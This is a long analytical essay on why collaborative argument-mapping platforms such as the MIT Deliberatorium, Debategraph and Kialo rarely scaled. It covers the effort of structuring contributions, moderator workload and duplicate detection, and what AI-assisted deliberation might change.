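# Why collaborative argument-mapping platforms rarely scaled, and what AI-assisted deliberation should learn

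## What an argument-mapping platform is and what it means for one to scale

An argument map is a record of a debate in which each point appears once, linked to the point it answers, supports or opposes. Philosophy and law teachers use these maps to train students, and planners and engineers use them to record why they chose one design over another. An argument-mapping platform is a website or program where many people build one map together, often about a contested public question. Researchers and companies have built these platforms since the 1980s. *Computer-supported argumentation* (Scheuer, Loll and colleagues, 2010) reviews 50 systems for making, teaching or analysing arguments. Of the 17 it classes by number of users, nine support collaboration and eight serve one person at a time. Most of the collaborative platforms stayed small or closed, while forums, which order a discussion by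 time and reply and require no structure, became familiar to millions of people.

### The parts of a map

Suppose a group is discussing how a government should cut greenhouse gas emissions. Mark Klein (2011), in *The MIT Deliberatorium*, a set of slides about the platform he built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), introduces mapping with this question. A slightly fuller version of his map might run:

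- Issue: What policy should the government use to cut emissions?
  - Idea: A carbon tax, which charges companies for each tonne they emit.
    - Pro: Companies know in advance what a tonne will cost them.
    - Con: Nobody knows in advance how far emissions will fall.
  - Idea: Cap and trade, which limits total emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits under the limit.
    - Pro: The government sets the total directly.
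    - Con: Industry will game the system.
      - Con: If the government auctions the permits, companies cannot lobby for free ones.

An issue is a question that needs an answer, and an idea is one possible answer. Pros and cons are arguments for and against an idea or another argument, so a con under a con is a counter-argument. An idea can also open a new issue. In Klein's version, the idea of cap and trade raises the issue of how the government should distribute the permits, and the two ideas under it are to give them away or to sell them to the highest bidder.

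People don't naturally write this way. A forum comment might read: "Cap and trade is a gift to industry, look at Europe, and at least a tax is predictable." That sentence contains an objection to cap and trade, some evidence for the objection, and an argument for the tax. On Klein's platform, the author had to split the comment into those three points, a step called unbundling, then search the map for where each belonged. If a point was already there, the author improved the existing entry instead of adding another, and the rules allowed only edits that strengthened the point. Moderators then checked structure and placement without judging the opinions, and readers saw only the points moderators had certified.

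### Wicked problems and the origin of IBIS

Issues, ideas, pros and cons come from the issue-based information system (IBIS), a notation for political planning that Kunz and Rittel (1970) proposed in *Issues as Elements of Information Systems*. The notation is easiest to understand alongside the account that Horst Rittel, a design theorist at Berkeley, gave of the problems planners face. *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (Rittel and Webber, 1972) separates "tame" problems from "wicked" ones. Finding checkmate in five moves is a tame problem because the goal is clear and the player can tell when it has been reached. Wicked problems include where to put a freeway and what to do about street crime.

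Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten properties, of which the most important here is that nobody can define such a problem without already having some solution in mind. Someone who traces poverty to poor mental health services has thereby proposed better mental health services. The work also has no definite end, so planners stop when they run out of time, money or patience. Answers are better or worse rather than true or false, and many parties are equally entitled to judge them. Rittel and Webber concluded that planning should be an argumentative process in which the participants gradually form a picture of the problem and its solution. If they are right, a useful record has to hold the questions as well as the answers, because people will disagree about the questions too.

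The first version of IBIS had more parts than the four in common use today. The abstract of the 1970 paper, which appears in CogNexus Institute's *Dedicated to Building Shared Understanding of Wicked Problems*, lists topics, issues, questions of fact, positions (Klein's "ideas"), arguments and model problems. It also mentions three manual versions that government agencies were testing. Noble and Rittel (1988) valued IBIS partly for its accountability, because observers as well as participants could trace a decision back to the reasoning behind it.

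In *Making Argumentation Serve Design*, Fischer, Lemke and colleagues (1991) looked back on a decade of early IBIS projects for the United Nations, the European Commission, the West German parliament and two German federal offices. None got past the pilot stage. The projects had generally had enough money, so they thought coincidence was an unlikely explanation and looked for faults in the method itself.

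### Graphs and trees

One fault they found in Rittel's notation was that real projects produced dense networks that were hard to follow. The notation allowed half a dozen relations between issues, such as "more general than", "similar to", "replaces" and "logical successor of". Raymond McCall, one of Fischer's co-authors, replaced all of these with a single relation. Issue A "serves" issue B if the answer to A influences the answer to B, and A is a subissue of B if A serves B and someone raised B first. A map built this way has one root question and looks nearly like a tree, though two issues can still share a subissue. It can also show that some answers depend on others, which the original IBIS could not express.

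A tree of pros and cons is simpler still. It starts from one claim, say "The government should tax carbon", and everything below is for or against the point directly above it. The debate site Kialo uses this form, which has no issues or cross-links, so a newcomer has little to learn. But because the tree doesn't include the question that the claim answers, users have to add a rival answer such as cap and trade as an objection to the tax or start a separate tree for it. An argument that bears on both policies, such as "Higher energy prices hit poor households hardest", can be a single point with two links in a graph, but a strict tree needs two copies of it, and people may answer one copy and miss the other. Designers have mixed the two forms, as in Klein's platform, which kept the IBIS elements but displayed them as an indented outline.

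Neither form tells a group what to choose. Klein (2007), in *The MIT Collaboratorium* (an earlier name for the Deliberatorium), calculated the number of possible choices for ten independent issues with ten ideas each. If a group may adopt any combination of ideas, each issue allows 2^10 combinations, and the whole map allows (2^10)^10, or more than 10^30. Klein reasonably blamed this on the complexity of the problems rather than on the maps, but a complete map can still leave its readers with nearly all of the deciding to do.

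### What maps were supposed to cure

Klein based his case for building a platform on a division of group software into three types, which he took from Aldo de Moor and Mark Aakhus. Sharing tools, such as forums, wikis and video sites, let people post content for others. Funnelling tools, such as online votes and prediction markets (in which people bet on outcomes), condense many opinions into one judgment. Argumentation tools lay out the questions, the options and the reasons. Klein thought sharing tools had reached enormous scale but left content disorganized, while argumentation tools organized it but were used only by tiny groups. Funnelling tools could find a group's preference among fixed options, but did not help people work out what the options should be. He proposed combining all three types in a platform with a shared map, a discussion page behind each point, and votes on the ideas.

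Klein's main complaint about sharing tools was repetition. He thought that in a long discussion, people repeat points because it is hard to tell whether someone has already made them, and that this makes the discussion even longer. Others keep quiet because they assume someone has already made their point. Klein later gave the example of a Google call for ideas that drew 150,000 entries, which took 3,000 people and nine extra months to sort. A map gives each point one logical place, so contributors know where to look for it.

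Forums also cover topics unevenly, and their coverage is hard to check because there is no overview and nobody is in charge. On a map, gaps are visible, such as an idea with no objections under it. Forum users gather with others who agree with them and meet only some of the arguments. A map puts the rival answers side by side under one question, though Klein conceded that nothing guarantees anyone will read the other side. He also hoped maps would lead to fewer quarrels, because repeating a point adds nothing to a map and opponents can each state their own case without overwriting the other's.

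Forums leave consensus hidden because they have no way to show members what they agree on. An argument map by itself is no better, and may be worse. If a thousand people think industry will game the permits and one person thinks auctions will prevent it, the map shows one point against one point. Only the votes and ratings that Klein borrowed from funnelling tools can show how many people hold each view.

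In 2007 most of these benefits were predictions based on the design. Klein's example was a map of the commentary on a speech by Tony Blair about politics and the media. Individual articles and blog posts had each made a few points, and the map combined them into a much fuller account of the debate. This is decent evidence that a map can represent a debate well, but no evidence that the participants would build the map themselves.

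### Four tests of scaling

Klein called this gap the key uncertainty of his approach. Most earlier systems had relied on a facilitator who drew the map during an in-person group discussion, and the online ones without a facilitator had involved about ten people per task. He nevertheless expected mapping to get easier with size. He argued that the number of distinct points in a debate grows more slowly than the number of participants, while the number of skilled editors grows in proportion to it. If N participants produce about N^a distinct points, with a below 1, and a fixed share c of the participants are editors, each editor has about N^(a−1)/c points to map. With a at one half, going from 100 participants to 10,000 cuts each editor's load tenfold.

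The weak step in this argument is that it leaves out the repeats editors have to handle. Someone must read a submission to know that it is a repeat. If each newcomer submits as much as earlier participants did, submissions grow in proportion to N and the load per editor doesn't fall. After a trial in Naples, Klein estimated that one moderator was needed for every 20 active authors.

An argument-mapping platform scales if participation keeps growing after the launch, the output stays usable, and staffing does not have to grow in proportion. A large number of accounts is not enough. Four tests show whether a platform has scaled in this sense.

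1. The number of active contributors. This counts people who add or improve points on a shared map, and leaves out readers and idle accounts. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, takes "large" to mean tens of thousands of users; Klein in 2007 was aiming for thousands. Totals can mislead here. Klein, in *Mark Klein*, his MIT web page, counts thousands of users of the Deliberatorium across organisations that include Intel and the Italian Democratic Party, which leaves open how many ever worked on the same map. Klein himself discounted a large online policy review from 1994 because its participants mostly commented on existing documents and hardly dealt with one another.

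2. Survival after the launch money ends. Klein's stated goal was "self-sustaining" deliberation. A grant or an enthusiastic sponsor can fill a platform for two weeks, so what counts is whether people still contribute once the grant, the course or the campaign is over. The IBIS pilots of the 1970s had money and important clients, and fail this test anyway.

3. Moderator work per contribution, in human time. At one moderator per 20 authors, a debate with 10,000 active authors needs 500 moderators. A single trial can't show how that ratio changes with size, and a platform passes only if the work per contribution falls as the platform grows.

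4. Use of the output by someone other than its authors. The user might be an official who draws on the map for a decision, or a later group that builds on it instead of starting again. Size is a poor guide to this. Fischer and colleagues described a physician, hired to try out McCall's software, who produced the equivalent of 500 single-spaced pages on health care policy in 11 weeks. He found the software very useful, but the map was itself the thing he had been hired to make.

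### Why the question has returned

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have changed what it takes to pass the moderator test. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) argues that summarising, sorting and moderating each extra person's comments now takes computing time instead of staff time, and that the price of running a model at the same quality has fallen about tenfold a year. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) suggests more broadly that AI may change the basic economics of collective action, which have kept deliberation to small groups.

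Models may also ease a trade-off that Grossi describes, in which a required format makes contributions easier to analyse but restricts how people write. People can write as they like if a program separates their points and adds the structure afterwards. *Guided Sensemaking* (2026) describes two systems that already do versions of this. Anastasiou and De Liddo's turns meeting transcripts into simplified IBIS maps, and Bhatia and Sukthankar's arranges loose comments from Polis, a site where people vote on one another's statements, into an IBIS-style tree. But a low price per comment does not show that the program puts comments in the right place, and it gives nobody a reason to come back after the launch or read the result.

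## The platforms, how much they were used and what became of them

Developers have launched dozens of argument-mapping platforms, but few have published how many users came back. *A Review of Argumentation for the Social Semantic Web*, by Schneider, Groza and Passant, covers 37 publicly available web tools that let people collaborate and explicitly supported argument, according to Jeuris (2018) in *Socratrees*. That is a better guide to the number of public platforms than Scheuer and colleagues' count of 50 systems, which included single-user software. Neither count shows how many people used each tool or how long it lasted. Jeuris, who built a mapping site at the Technical University of Denmark, thought such tools remained a niche outside research and that Kialo was probably the most popular.

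For his doctoral thesis, *Deliberation and Decision Making Online*, King (2018) studied a dozen platforms and tools and interviewed ten people who had built or tested them. Some of the dozen were not maps, such as a card game and the statement-voting site Polis. He found that people had mostly used the platforms on a small scale and as experiments.

The table covers nine well-known platforms. Most of the figures come from the developers, and many are missing. The Deliberatorium's status comes from the Civic Tech Field Guide (2021), a directory of software for civic participation, and Kialo's user count comes from its own listing in Google's add-on store.

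| Platform | Years | Sponsor or founder | Peak use | Source of the figure | Present status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gIBIS | Late 1980s | Jeff Conklin, at the research consortium MCC | Unknown | None | Gave way to QuestMap, then Compendium |
| Compendium | Mid-1990s to 2014 | NYNEX, later the Compendium Institute | Unknown | None | Still downloadable, no longer maintained |
| TruthMapping | From 2006 | Jack Paulus | About 1,000 users | Its developer, in King | Running in 2018, unknown since |
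| Debatepedia | From 2007 | Unknown | Unknown | None | Unknown |
| Deliberatorium | From 2007 | MIT | 220 students on one map | King | Inactive, according to the Civic Tech Field Guide |
| Debategraph | From 2008 | Peter Baldwin and David Price | Unknown | None | Running in 2018, unknown since |
| Cohere, later Evidence Hub | By 2010 | The Open University | Unknown | None | Several hubs running in 2017, unknown since |
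| Argüman | From 2014 | Developers in Turkey | Unknown | None | Public site down by 2023 |
| Kialo | From 2017 | Kialo Inc. | Over one million users | Kialo, in 2025 | Running |

Six of the nine rows have no user count, and the counts in the other three measure different things. TruthMapping's 1,000 users include people who only read. Research on forums suggests that about 90% of participants contribute little or nothing, and Paulus told King he had seen much the same on his site. If so, perhaps 100 people did most of the mapping. The Deliberatorium's 220 users were students in a trial, and Kialo's million users may include everyone who ever made an account.

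### Debategraph and its clients

Peter Baldwin, a former Australian minister for higher education, founded Debategraph with David Price in March 2008. Its maps used the issues, positions and arguments of IBIS, plus many other types of link, such as those marking two points as equivalent or inconsistent. Anyone could edit a public map and rate its points, and stronger arguments got thicker arrows. Clicking on a point rearranged the map around it, so readers did not have to take in the whole graph at once.

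Well-known organisations quickly took up Debategraph. The Independent, a British newspaper, used it for a map on peace in the Middle East in February 2009. The White House used it for a discussion of open government that year, and the UK Foreign Office and CNN used it in 2010. King also lists the UK Prime Minister's Office and the Gates Foundation as users, and judges Debategraph one of the most successful platforms in his study because so many organisations had used it. According to its site, Debategraph was in use in over 100 countries. But the list of organisations doesn't show how many people worked on any of the maps, and one visitor is enough to add a country to the count.

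The studies King collected are small, and their results are mixed. When Tambouris and colleagues (2011) tried Debategraph with policy makers and experts on European legislation, three of the experts found the interface rather easy and two found it rather difficult. Crossley-Frolick (2017) had a politics class use Debategraph to debate climate policy and sex trafficking. The students understood the topics better afterwards, but they had trouble navigating the site, and strangers began editing their debates.

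Bullen and Price (2015) used Debategraph to analyse obesity policy. One policy maker in the study liked the map as a clear way to collect different kinds of evidence, but was less interested in using it for debate. Collecting evidence is a real use, but a few analysts could have made such a map without a crowd. Price doubted that a crowd could be found, telling King that most people, most of the time, "do not want to be confronted with the complexity of issues".

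### Argüman and the limits of open code

A group of developers, largely in Turkey, started Argüman in 2014 as free software and ran a public debate site on it. Users connected each point to the one above it with "because", "but" or "however", which is nearly the least notation a map can have, and could flag a point as a fallacy. The site had a Turkish-language version and a version for phones.

Argüman displayed each debate as one large tree. In a 2018 MIT thesis, An Yuan observed that these trees could become extremely dense and that the interface gave users little help in deciding which arguments deserved attention. The public site was down by 2023. It is not known why, or whether the design was at fault.

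Argüman shows that open code protects a platform's software better than its debates. Anyone is free to use Argüman's code to start a new site, but that site would begin without Argüman's users. Compendium's developers also released their full source code, in 2009, and its users organised in 2012 to carry on the work themselves, but the last release came out in January 2014.

### Kialo's public site

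Kialo took longer than most of the platforms to open to the public. According to Media Bias/Fact Check's profile of the site, *Kialo*, Errikos Pitsos started it as a research project in 2011, opened it to the public in 2017 and added a version for schools in 2019. In 2018 Pitsos said the company would make money by selling the software to other companies for making decisions. As of 2023 the public site had no revenue or advertisements, and it is unclear who was paying for it.

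Kialo shows the pros and cons of each claim in two columns and keeps every claim under 500 characters. Each debate is a simple tree of claims, except that it can start from several theses (the claims at the top), such as rival policies, and users can link a claim into a second place instead of writing it again. Jeuris found that people hardly used the links, perhaps because a claim written for one place often makes no sense in another.

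Readers can rate on a five-point scale how much impact a claim has on the claim above it. The site sorts claims by their average rating and can show the ratings of supporters and opponents of the thesis separately. This partly shows how many people hold each view.

Kialo's *Participant Roles and Permissions*, a help page, describes six roles. A Viewer can only read, while a Suggester can propose claims that an Admin must approve. A Writer can add claims and edit their own, and an Editor can also change, move or delete other people's. Admins invite participants and assign roles. The Owner, usually the person who created the debate, has the same powers as an Admin, but Admins cannot demote them.

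Editors can also mark a claim for review, which notifies its author. Kialo's *Marking a Claim for Review* lists eight possible problems:

- The claim has no evidence or supporting claims.
- It makes no argument.
- It is hard to understand.
- It is vulgar or abusive.
- It repeats another claim.
- It has no logical connection to the claim above.
- It contains more than one point.
- It belongs somewhere else.

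On Kialo's public site, moderators do much of the work that Klein gave to authors and moderators on the Deliberatorium. According to *AI in the Gray* (2023), a study that compared language models' answers with Kialo debates, the moderators vet every contribution for relevance and repetition. *Putting Context in Context* (2024) adds that they correct grammar, check whether a claim really supports or opposes the one above, and move misplaced claims.

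By July 2023 Kialo said it had more than 18,000 public debates, 720,000 claims and one million votes, or about 40 claims per debate and 1.4 votes per claim. At that average, at least half the claims must have had two votes or fewer, so the ratings used to sort them often reflect the views of one or two people.

The claims were also unevenly spread across debates. *AI in the Gray* collected about 2,900 popular debates, with a mean of 131 arguments and a median of 52. These made up a sixth of Kialo's debates but held about 380,000 arguments, roughly half of all the claims Kialo reported that year. The remaining debates would average about 23 claims each. A handful of people can write 23 claims in an evening, and even the median popular debate, with 52, does not need many contributors.

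### Kialo's move into schools

The version for schools, Kialo Edu, has the same claim tree, but all its discussions are private. Kialo advises teachers against using the public site with students, for privacy reasons. According to Canadian Teacher Magazine (2026), a teacher who makes students Suggesters can vet each post before the class sees it. The software also counts each student's claims, contributions and votes, which the teacher can use to spot students who are barely taking part or to give grades.

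These features deal with two of the hardest problems of an open platform. Students contribute because it is part of their course, and the teacher can moderate. A class of 20 or 25 also has roughly one moderator for every 20 authors, the ratio Klein thought a map needed.

The software has spread widely in schools. Kialo (2025) reported that it was now a standard part of Moodle, a program for running courses, throughout the Austrian school system. Every Austrian teacher therefore has access to it, though this does not show how many use it. In June 2025, the classroom add-on's listing in Google's store showed more than 53,000 installations and included the claim of over one million users. Students may well make up a large part of that million.

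If they do, the figure is evidence that the software spread across many small groups, not that any large group built a map together. A million students in classes of 25 would make 40,000 private maps, each with at most 25 authors.

### How the platforms do on the four tests

No platform in the table has been shown to have had thousands of people actively contributing to one map, let alone the tens of thousands that Grossi counts as large. Climate CoLab, an MIT project that invited the public to propose plans for dealing with climate change, comes closest. King reports that it had more than 85,000 participants, and its online debates used much the same notation as the Deliberatorium. But the project built these debates around contests with expert judges and a $10,000 prize, so many participants may have come for the contests and never used a map.

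More platforms count as successes if the measure is survival. TruthMapping was still getting visitors and new maps after ten years, although Paulus could not work on it full time. It survived because it cost little to run, and it stayed small. Philosophy, its most popular subject, had 89 maps. Kialo has now run for nine years, but its source of money is unclear, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it still depends on its launch funding.

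The evidence on moderation is thin. Paulus told King that TruthMapping needed no moderators, and most of the developers King interviewed had seen little trouble with noise or abuse. King warned that their users were largely self-selected and so unlikely to strain the platforms. Klein told him that about 1% of a crowd would have to be moderators, which matches the estimate of one for every 20 active authors if a fifth of the crowd write and the rest only read. By either estimate, the number of moderators grows in proportion to the crowd, which fails the test. Kialo must have the best data on this question, but its moderators' hours are not public.

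Other people have made good use of Kialo's debates, though in a way its founder hardly planned for. Computer scientists use them as data because every author has to label a claim as for or against the claim above it. *Putting Context in Context*, for example, used them to test programs that detect whether one statement supports another. The recorded cases of maps that helped somebody make a decision are Debategraph's obesity map and a few similar ones, and their users were specialists.

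### Classrooms, facilitated meetings and expert teams

Schools had adopted argument mapping before Kialo Edu. The company behind Rationale, a program for drawing argument maps, also sold nearly the same software to organisations as a decision-making tool called BCisive. King reports that the educational version did better and the company shifted its attention to that version. Timo ter Berg, who worked on both, suggested that mapping slows decisions down. A teacher can require students to use it anyway, while people in a firm can dismiss it as too slow.

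The evidence that students learn more from argument mapping is weaker than its spread suggests. In *Charting the field*, a review of research in higher education, Chang, Lin and Hwang (2025) found that web-based mapping tools had become more common but that robust evidence for them was scarce. Van Gelder and colleagues (2004) had reported a 20% improvement on a standard test of critical thinking among students taught with maps. But most of the supporting studies were small, and results often depended on feedback from a skilled instructor, which many courses have no time for. Kialo holds the lowest of the four evidence ratings in American education law, a rating that requires a reasoned account of why a product should work. Studies of what students learn from Kialo are still to come.

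Mapping was also used in facilitated meetings. Al Selvin and Maarten Sierhuis began Compendium in the mid-1990s at NYNEX, an American telephone company, building on Conklin's earlier gIBIS and QuestMap. It suited a method called dialogue mapping, in which a trained facilitator draws the map while the group talks. Only the facilitator has to know the notation, so the others can speak normally. Development lasted nearly 20 years, with contributions from the telephone company Verizon and the Open University. The number of meetings that used Compendium is unknown. Each one needed a facilitator, so holding more meetings required more trained staff.

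Small expert groups have also kept using maps. The Open University's Evidence Hub, which grew out of Cohere, ran a closed site for the Institute of Health Visiting, a British body for community nurses. Parmenides, which asked the public a structured series of questions about a government proposal, had only four current public debates when King examined it, and its developers had by then turned mainly to private work in law. In all these settings, a student, facilitator or analyst is responsible for the mapping, and the group is small enough for one person to keep the map in order.

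### Whether "rarely scaled" is a fair verdict

The record probably makes the platforms look more successful than they were. King chose his cases partly because they showed evidence of success or sustained participation, and most of the people he interviewed had built the platform they were describing. A site that closed after three months would seldom appear in his study or anyone else's. The record also understates use somewhat, since companies can run private debates on Kialo and other platforms without outsiders knowing.

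Not every discontinued prototype should count as a failure. Researchers often build software to answer a question and have no plan to run it afterwards. Jeuris opened his site Socratrees for six weeks, and 18 users posted 128 statements. The study was exploratory, and its small size is not evidence that the design could not have grown. Lack of funding is a simpler explanation for some of the closures. One developer told King that funders had shifted from paying for new tools to extending existing ones.

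Debate sites without maps also close. *PAKT* (2024) reports that debate.org, where people argued one-on-one over several rounds or answered opinion polls, ran from October 2007 to June 2022 and closed because of low activity. It hosted 81,800 debates in total and had 53,039 registered users near the end. If Kialo's count is right, the largest mapping platform has had about 19 times as many users as this fairly well-known site. Perhaps few people want to spend their free time on formal debate of any kind.

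The fairest platforms to judge are therefore those that aimed at a wide public and stayed open for years: TruthMapping, Debatepedia, Debategraph, Argüman and Kialo. Only Kialo has reported a large number of users, and none of the five is known to have gathered thousands of active contributors on one map. It is therefore fair to say that such platforms rarely scaled, if "scaled" refers to people building a map together and not to the number of accounts or classrooms. Five cases with so many missing figures are much weaker evidence about the cause. Still, Debategraph had famous clients and Argüman's code was free, so neither a lack of publicity nor the price of software can be the whole explanation.

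## The view that building a map takes too much work

A common explanation for why the platforms stayed small is that adding to a map is hard work. A forum user types a comment and posts it, while a Deliberatorium user had to split the comment into separate points and find a place on the map for each one. On this view, most people give up partway or never start.

Designers of mapping platforms have often said that building a map takes too much work. Klein wrote in 2007 that mapping took time and skill, and that participants often found it burdensome. In *BCause* (2023), a paper about their own discussion platform, Anastasiou and De Liddo blamed the slow spread of mapping tools mainly on poor usability. They described an "argumentative winter" in which people distrusted mapping tools, largely because the tools were so hard to learn. *Reason Against the Machine* (2021), a review of software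 for mass deliberation, also warns that maps can be slow to learn and that they restrict social interaction.

### One comment, step by step

In a debate about whether Italy should use biofuels, someone might want to say, "Biofuel makes food more expensive, so we should only make it from waste, and then farmers wouldn't have to pay to get rid of the waste." Typing this on a forum takes less than a minute, but entering it on the Deliberatorium would take five steps.

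1. Splitting. The comment makes three points: biofuel raises food prices, Italy should make biofuel only from waste, and farmers would save on waste disposal. Each point has to make sense alone, so the author must replace "it" and "the stuff" and drop "so" and "then".

2. Labelling. The point about food prices is a con, the proposal to use waste is an idea, and the saving for farmers is a pro. But an idea has to answer an issue, and the only issue on the map may be "Should Italy use biofuels?" The author then has to add another, such as "What should Italy make biofuel from?"

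3. Searching. The author looks for each point on the map. Someone may have written "Energy crops take land away from food crops", which a search for "food prices" will miss. An author who does find it has to decide whether it is the same point, since the loss of farmland is one reason why prices would rise.

4. Placing. The point about food prices could be a con under the idea of growing crops for fuel. It could also be a pro under the idea of using only waste, because waste doesn't compete with food. Each point may appear only once, so the author has to choose.

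5. Entering. The author fills in an entry for each new point and waits for a moderator to certify it. If something is wrong, a moderator leaves a comment explaining the problem, and the author has to come back and fix it.

Mapping a 25-word sentence has taken three or four entries, at least three searches and several decisions that most people have never had to make.

Forum comments also take work, because someone has to make sense of them later. In an entry on the Management Innovation eXchange, a website that collects ideas about management, Klein described a web forum at Intel where 300 people wrote 1,000 posts. A team then spent more than 160 hours summarising them. A mapping platform has contributors do much of this work at the start. Intel's team presumably did the summarising as part of their jobs, but a volunteer who finds the sorting tedious can leave.

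### The argument against required structure

A general version of this argument is older than most of the public platforms. In *Formality Considered Harmful*, Shipman and Marshall (1999) drew on their experience designing interactive computer systems and working with their users. They concluded that many unexpected difficulties arose because users were unwilling or unable to spell out structure they had left implicit. When a program required them to do so, people rejected the format or found ways around it.

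Some users are unwilling to label a point and others are unable to, and these are different problems. An unwilling user may know that a point is an objection to the carbon tax but think the label isn't worth the trouble. Another user may not have worked out yet what the thought is. *Tenfold*, the software research lab Ink & Switch's account of its first ten years, adds that the structure a program requires may not exist, in which case the user has to enter something false to continue.

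Cristiano Ferri Faria, who worked on an online discussion site for the Brazilian House of Representatives, responded to Klein's entry on the Management Innovation eXchange by pointing out that some people only want to give a testimony. Someone who describes losing a job when a factory closed may have given useful evidence, but the story is not obviously an issue, an idea, a pro or a con. Faria suggested letting people write as they liked, and accepted that this would mean more work for moderators.

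Shipman and Marshall thought that software still needed some structure. They recommended letting people begin with loose material and add structure gradually, with help from the program. Their criticism therefore applies to platforms that require people to structure their ideas as they write, and much less to a map that a facilitator or analyst draws from what people have said.

Klein expected less resistance in large groups. Colleagues in a small group often stay vague to avoid conflict, so they may dislike a program that forces them to be explicit. Strangers online have less of a relationship to protect, and vague remarks are more likely to confuse them. This could plausibly make a large crowd more willing to use a map, but it doesn't suggest that they would be better at using one.

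### The Naples trial

The Deliberatorium's trial at the University of Naples in December 2007 is the most detailed evidence of how people cope with the work. Klein and two researchers at the university, Luca Iandoli and Giuseppe Zollo, gave 220 graduate engineering students three weeks to map what use Italy should make of biofuels. The students wrote about 3,000 posts, and moderators certified about 1,900 of them. The students also wrote about 2,000 comments, which did not have to follow the map's structure. According to Klein, experts on the subject found the map remarkably comprehensive and well organised.

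Klein reported that about two thirds of the posts needed no changes before certification, and that the number of corrections per post fell by 35% after the first weeks. In his entry on the Management Innovation eXchange, he instead reported that the share of correctly structured posts rose from two thirds at the start to about 85% by the end. Most of the remaining mistakes were simple, such as labelling a pro as an idea. The students were not experts in mapping, so this is good evidence that educated people can learn the notation within a few weeks.

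But the two-thirds figure may be too high. It comes from a chart of how many corrections posts needed before certification, which presumably leaves out the 1,100 posts that moderators never certified. If so, only about 1,270 of the 3,000 posts, or 42%, are known to have been right the first time. The uncertified posts might have been repeats, off topic or still waiting when the trial ended.

Moderators also did some of the mapping. According to MIT, their role included moving posts to the right part of the map. MIT Sloan Management Review's *A New Way to Collaborate* reports that they helped decide where posts should go and were critical to keeping the map logical. If they sometimes moved a post without sending it back to its author, the count of corrections may understate how often students put posts in the wrong place.

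MIT Sloan Management Review pointed out that the students may also have thought taking part would affect their grades, which would have given them a strong reason to persevere. The trial is therefore much better evidence of whether people can build a map than of whether volunteers would be willing to.

*Mediating debate through on-line large-scale argumentation* (Gurkan, Iandoli, Klein and Zollo, 2010), a later paper on the trial, reports that 160 members created around 5,000 posts, which is almost certainly the sum of the 3,000 posts and the 2,000 comments. Gurkan et al. knew of no larger single online argument map. Klein's entry on the Management Innovation eXchange gives a total of nearly 2,000 posts, which matches the number that moderators certified.

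The difference in membership is harder to explain. *Supporting Collaborative Deliberation Using a Large-Scale Argumentation System* (Iandoli and Klein, 2008) also gave 220. Perhaps 220 students had accounts and only 160 of them contributed. If so, more than a quarter of the students contributed nothing, even though their grades may have depended on it.

Iandoli and Zollo found that it took substantial moderation to keep the map in order and make users confident with the notation. They also found that users communicated a good deal outside the map, possibly because the notation got in the way of normal conversation. Shipman and Marshall would have predicted much the same. Still, the students built the map, so the notation did not stop them from contributing.

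### Moderators for 10,000 authors

A debate with 10,000 active authors would need 500 moderators by Klein's estimate of one for every 20 authors. MIT Sloan Management Review puts the researchers' estimate at 5% to 10% of active users, which could double that number.

The trial itself used far fewer moderators. According to Klein's entry on the Management Innovation eXchange, two part-time moderators were enough to support it, or one per 80 students if 160 took part and one per 110 if all 220 did. In a later trial at Intel, one moderator supported 73 voluntary contributors with very little effort. At these rates, 10,000 authors would need only about 90 to 140 moderators. It is unclear why Klein's estimate was so much higher than the number he had used. Two moderators may have been too few to keep up, which would also help explain the 1,100 uncertified posts.

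Even the lower numbers imply a lot of work. If 10,000 authors each posted at the same rate as the 160 students in Naples, they would produce about 187,500 posts in three weeks. If a moderator needed three minutes to read a post, check its place on the map and reply to the author, moderating them all would take about 9,400 hours, or 78 people working full time for the three weeks, and the hours would grow in proportion to the number of authors.

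Klein hoped that a growing crowd would supply its own moderators. This would solve the workload problem if one author in 20 were able and willing to moderate. Software could also do some of the work. *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation* (Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong, 2026) describes a platform where it already does so in live discussions among 8 to 15 people.

### Finding duplicates

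Repeats get harder to find as a map grows because any two posts might make the same point. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n posts, so doubling the number of posts roughly quadruples the number of pairs. The 5,000 posts in the later Naples paper form 12,497,500 pairs, or about 4.5 million if we leave out the 2,000 comments, which could repeat one another freely.

The map narrows the search, so nobody has to compare all these pairs. If every point has ten others below it, four levels can hold more than 5,000 points, and a contributor who takes the right branch at each level has to read at most 40 titles.

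But this only works if contributors agree on which branch is right. If a newcomer has a 90% chance at each level of choosing the same branch as the person who first entered the point, the chance of matching at four levels in a row is 0.9^4, or about 66%. In the other third of cases, even a careful newcomer looks in the wrong place, finds nothing and adds a duplicate. A keyword search will catch some duplicates, but not those worded differently. Klein had tried software that suggested where a post belonged, but switched it off because it was not accurate enough.

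### Would a lighter structure be enough?

Many designers have replied that the notation is the problem and that a simpler one would solve it. Evidence from the public platforms is mixed. Kialo reports far more users than any of the IBIS platforms, but Argüman was about as simple as Kialo and its public site closed. Trials of three lighter designs give more detail about which parts of the work simpler software can remove.

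In Socratrees, Jeuris reduced the notation to statements that support or oppose one another. Users had to search before adding a statement, keep it under 120 characters, and word it so that it made sense anywhere on the site. "Wind turbines are more effective" breaks the last rule because it doesn't say what they are more effective than.

Of the 238 people who visited Socratrees during its trial, 59 signed up and 32 used it, including Jeuris, who was also the moderator. Jeuris added 246 statements and 286 links between statements, about two thirds of all the statements and more than three quarters of the links. The 18 other contributors added 128 statements and 85 links. They added fewer links per statement than Jeuris did, perhaps because they found linking harder than writing or because they started more new topics.

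Most users learned to contribute with little guidance, but one complained of spending "a tremendous amount of energy" fitting statements to the rules. A common concern was that the site required skills that mainly people with higher education have. But when Jeuris asked what would make them contribute more, users mostly wanted a larger community and topical debates, and they did not ask for a simpler design. This is evidence against the view that mapping takes too much work, but it is not very strong, because only 14 people answered the survey and those who most disliked the work had probably already left.

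**D-BAS.** The Dialog-Based Argumentation System, built at the University of Düsseldorf, goes further by hiding the map behind a conversation. A user chooses a proposal, such as recording lectures, and completes a sentence that stops at "because". The program then shows an argument from another participant and offers a choice of responses. The user can reject the argument's premise, accept the whole argument, deny that the premise supports the conclusion, say there is a stronger argument on the other side, or move on. The program uses that choice to place the user's next statement in the map. It also lists similar statements as the user types, so the user can pick one instead of repeating it.

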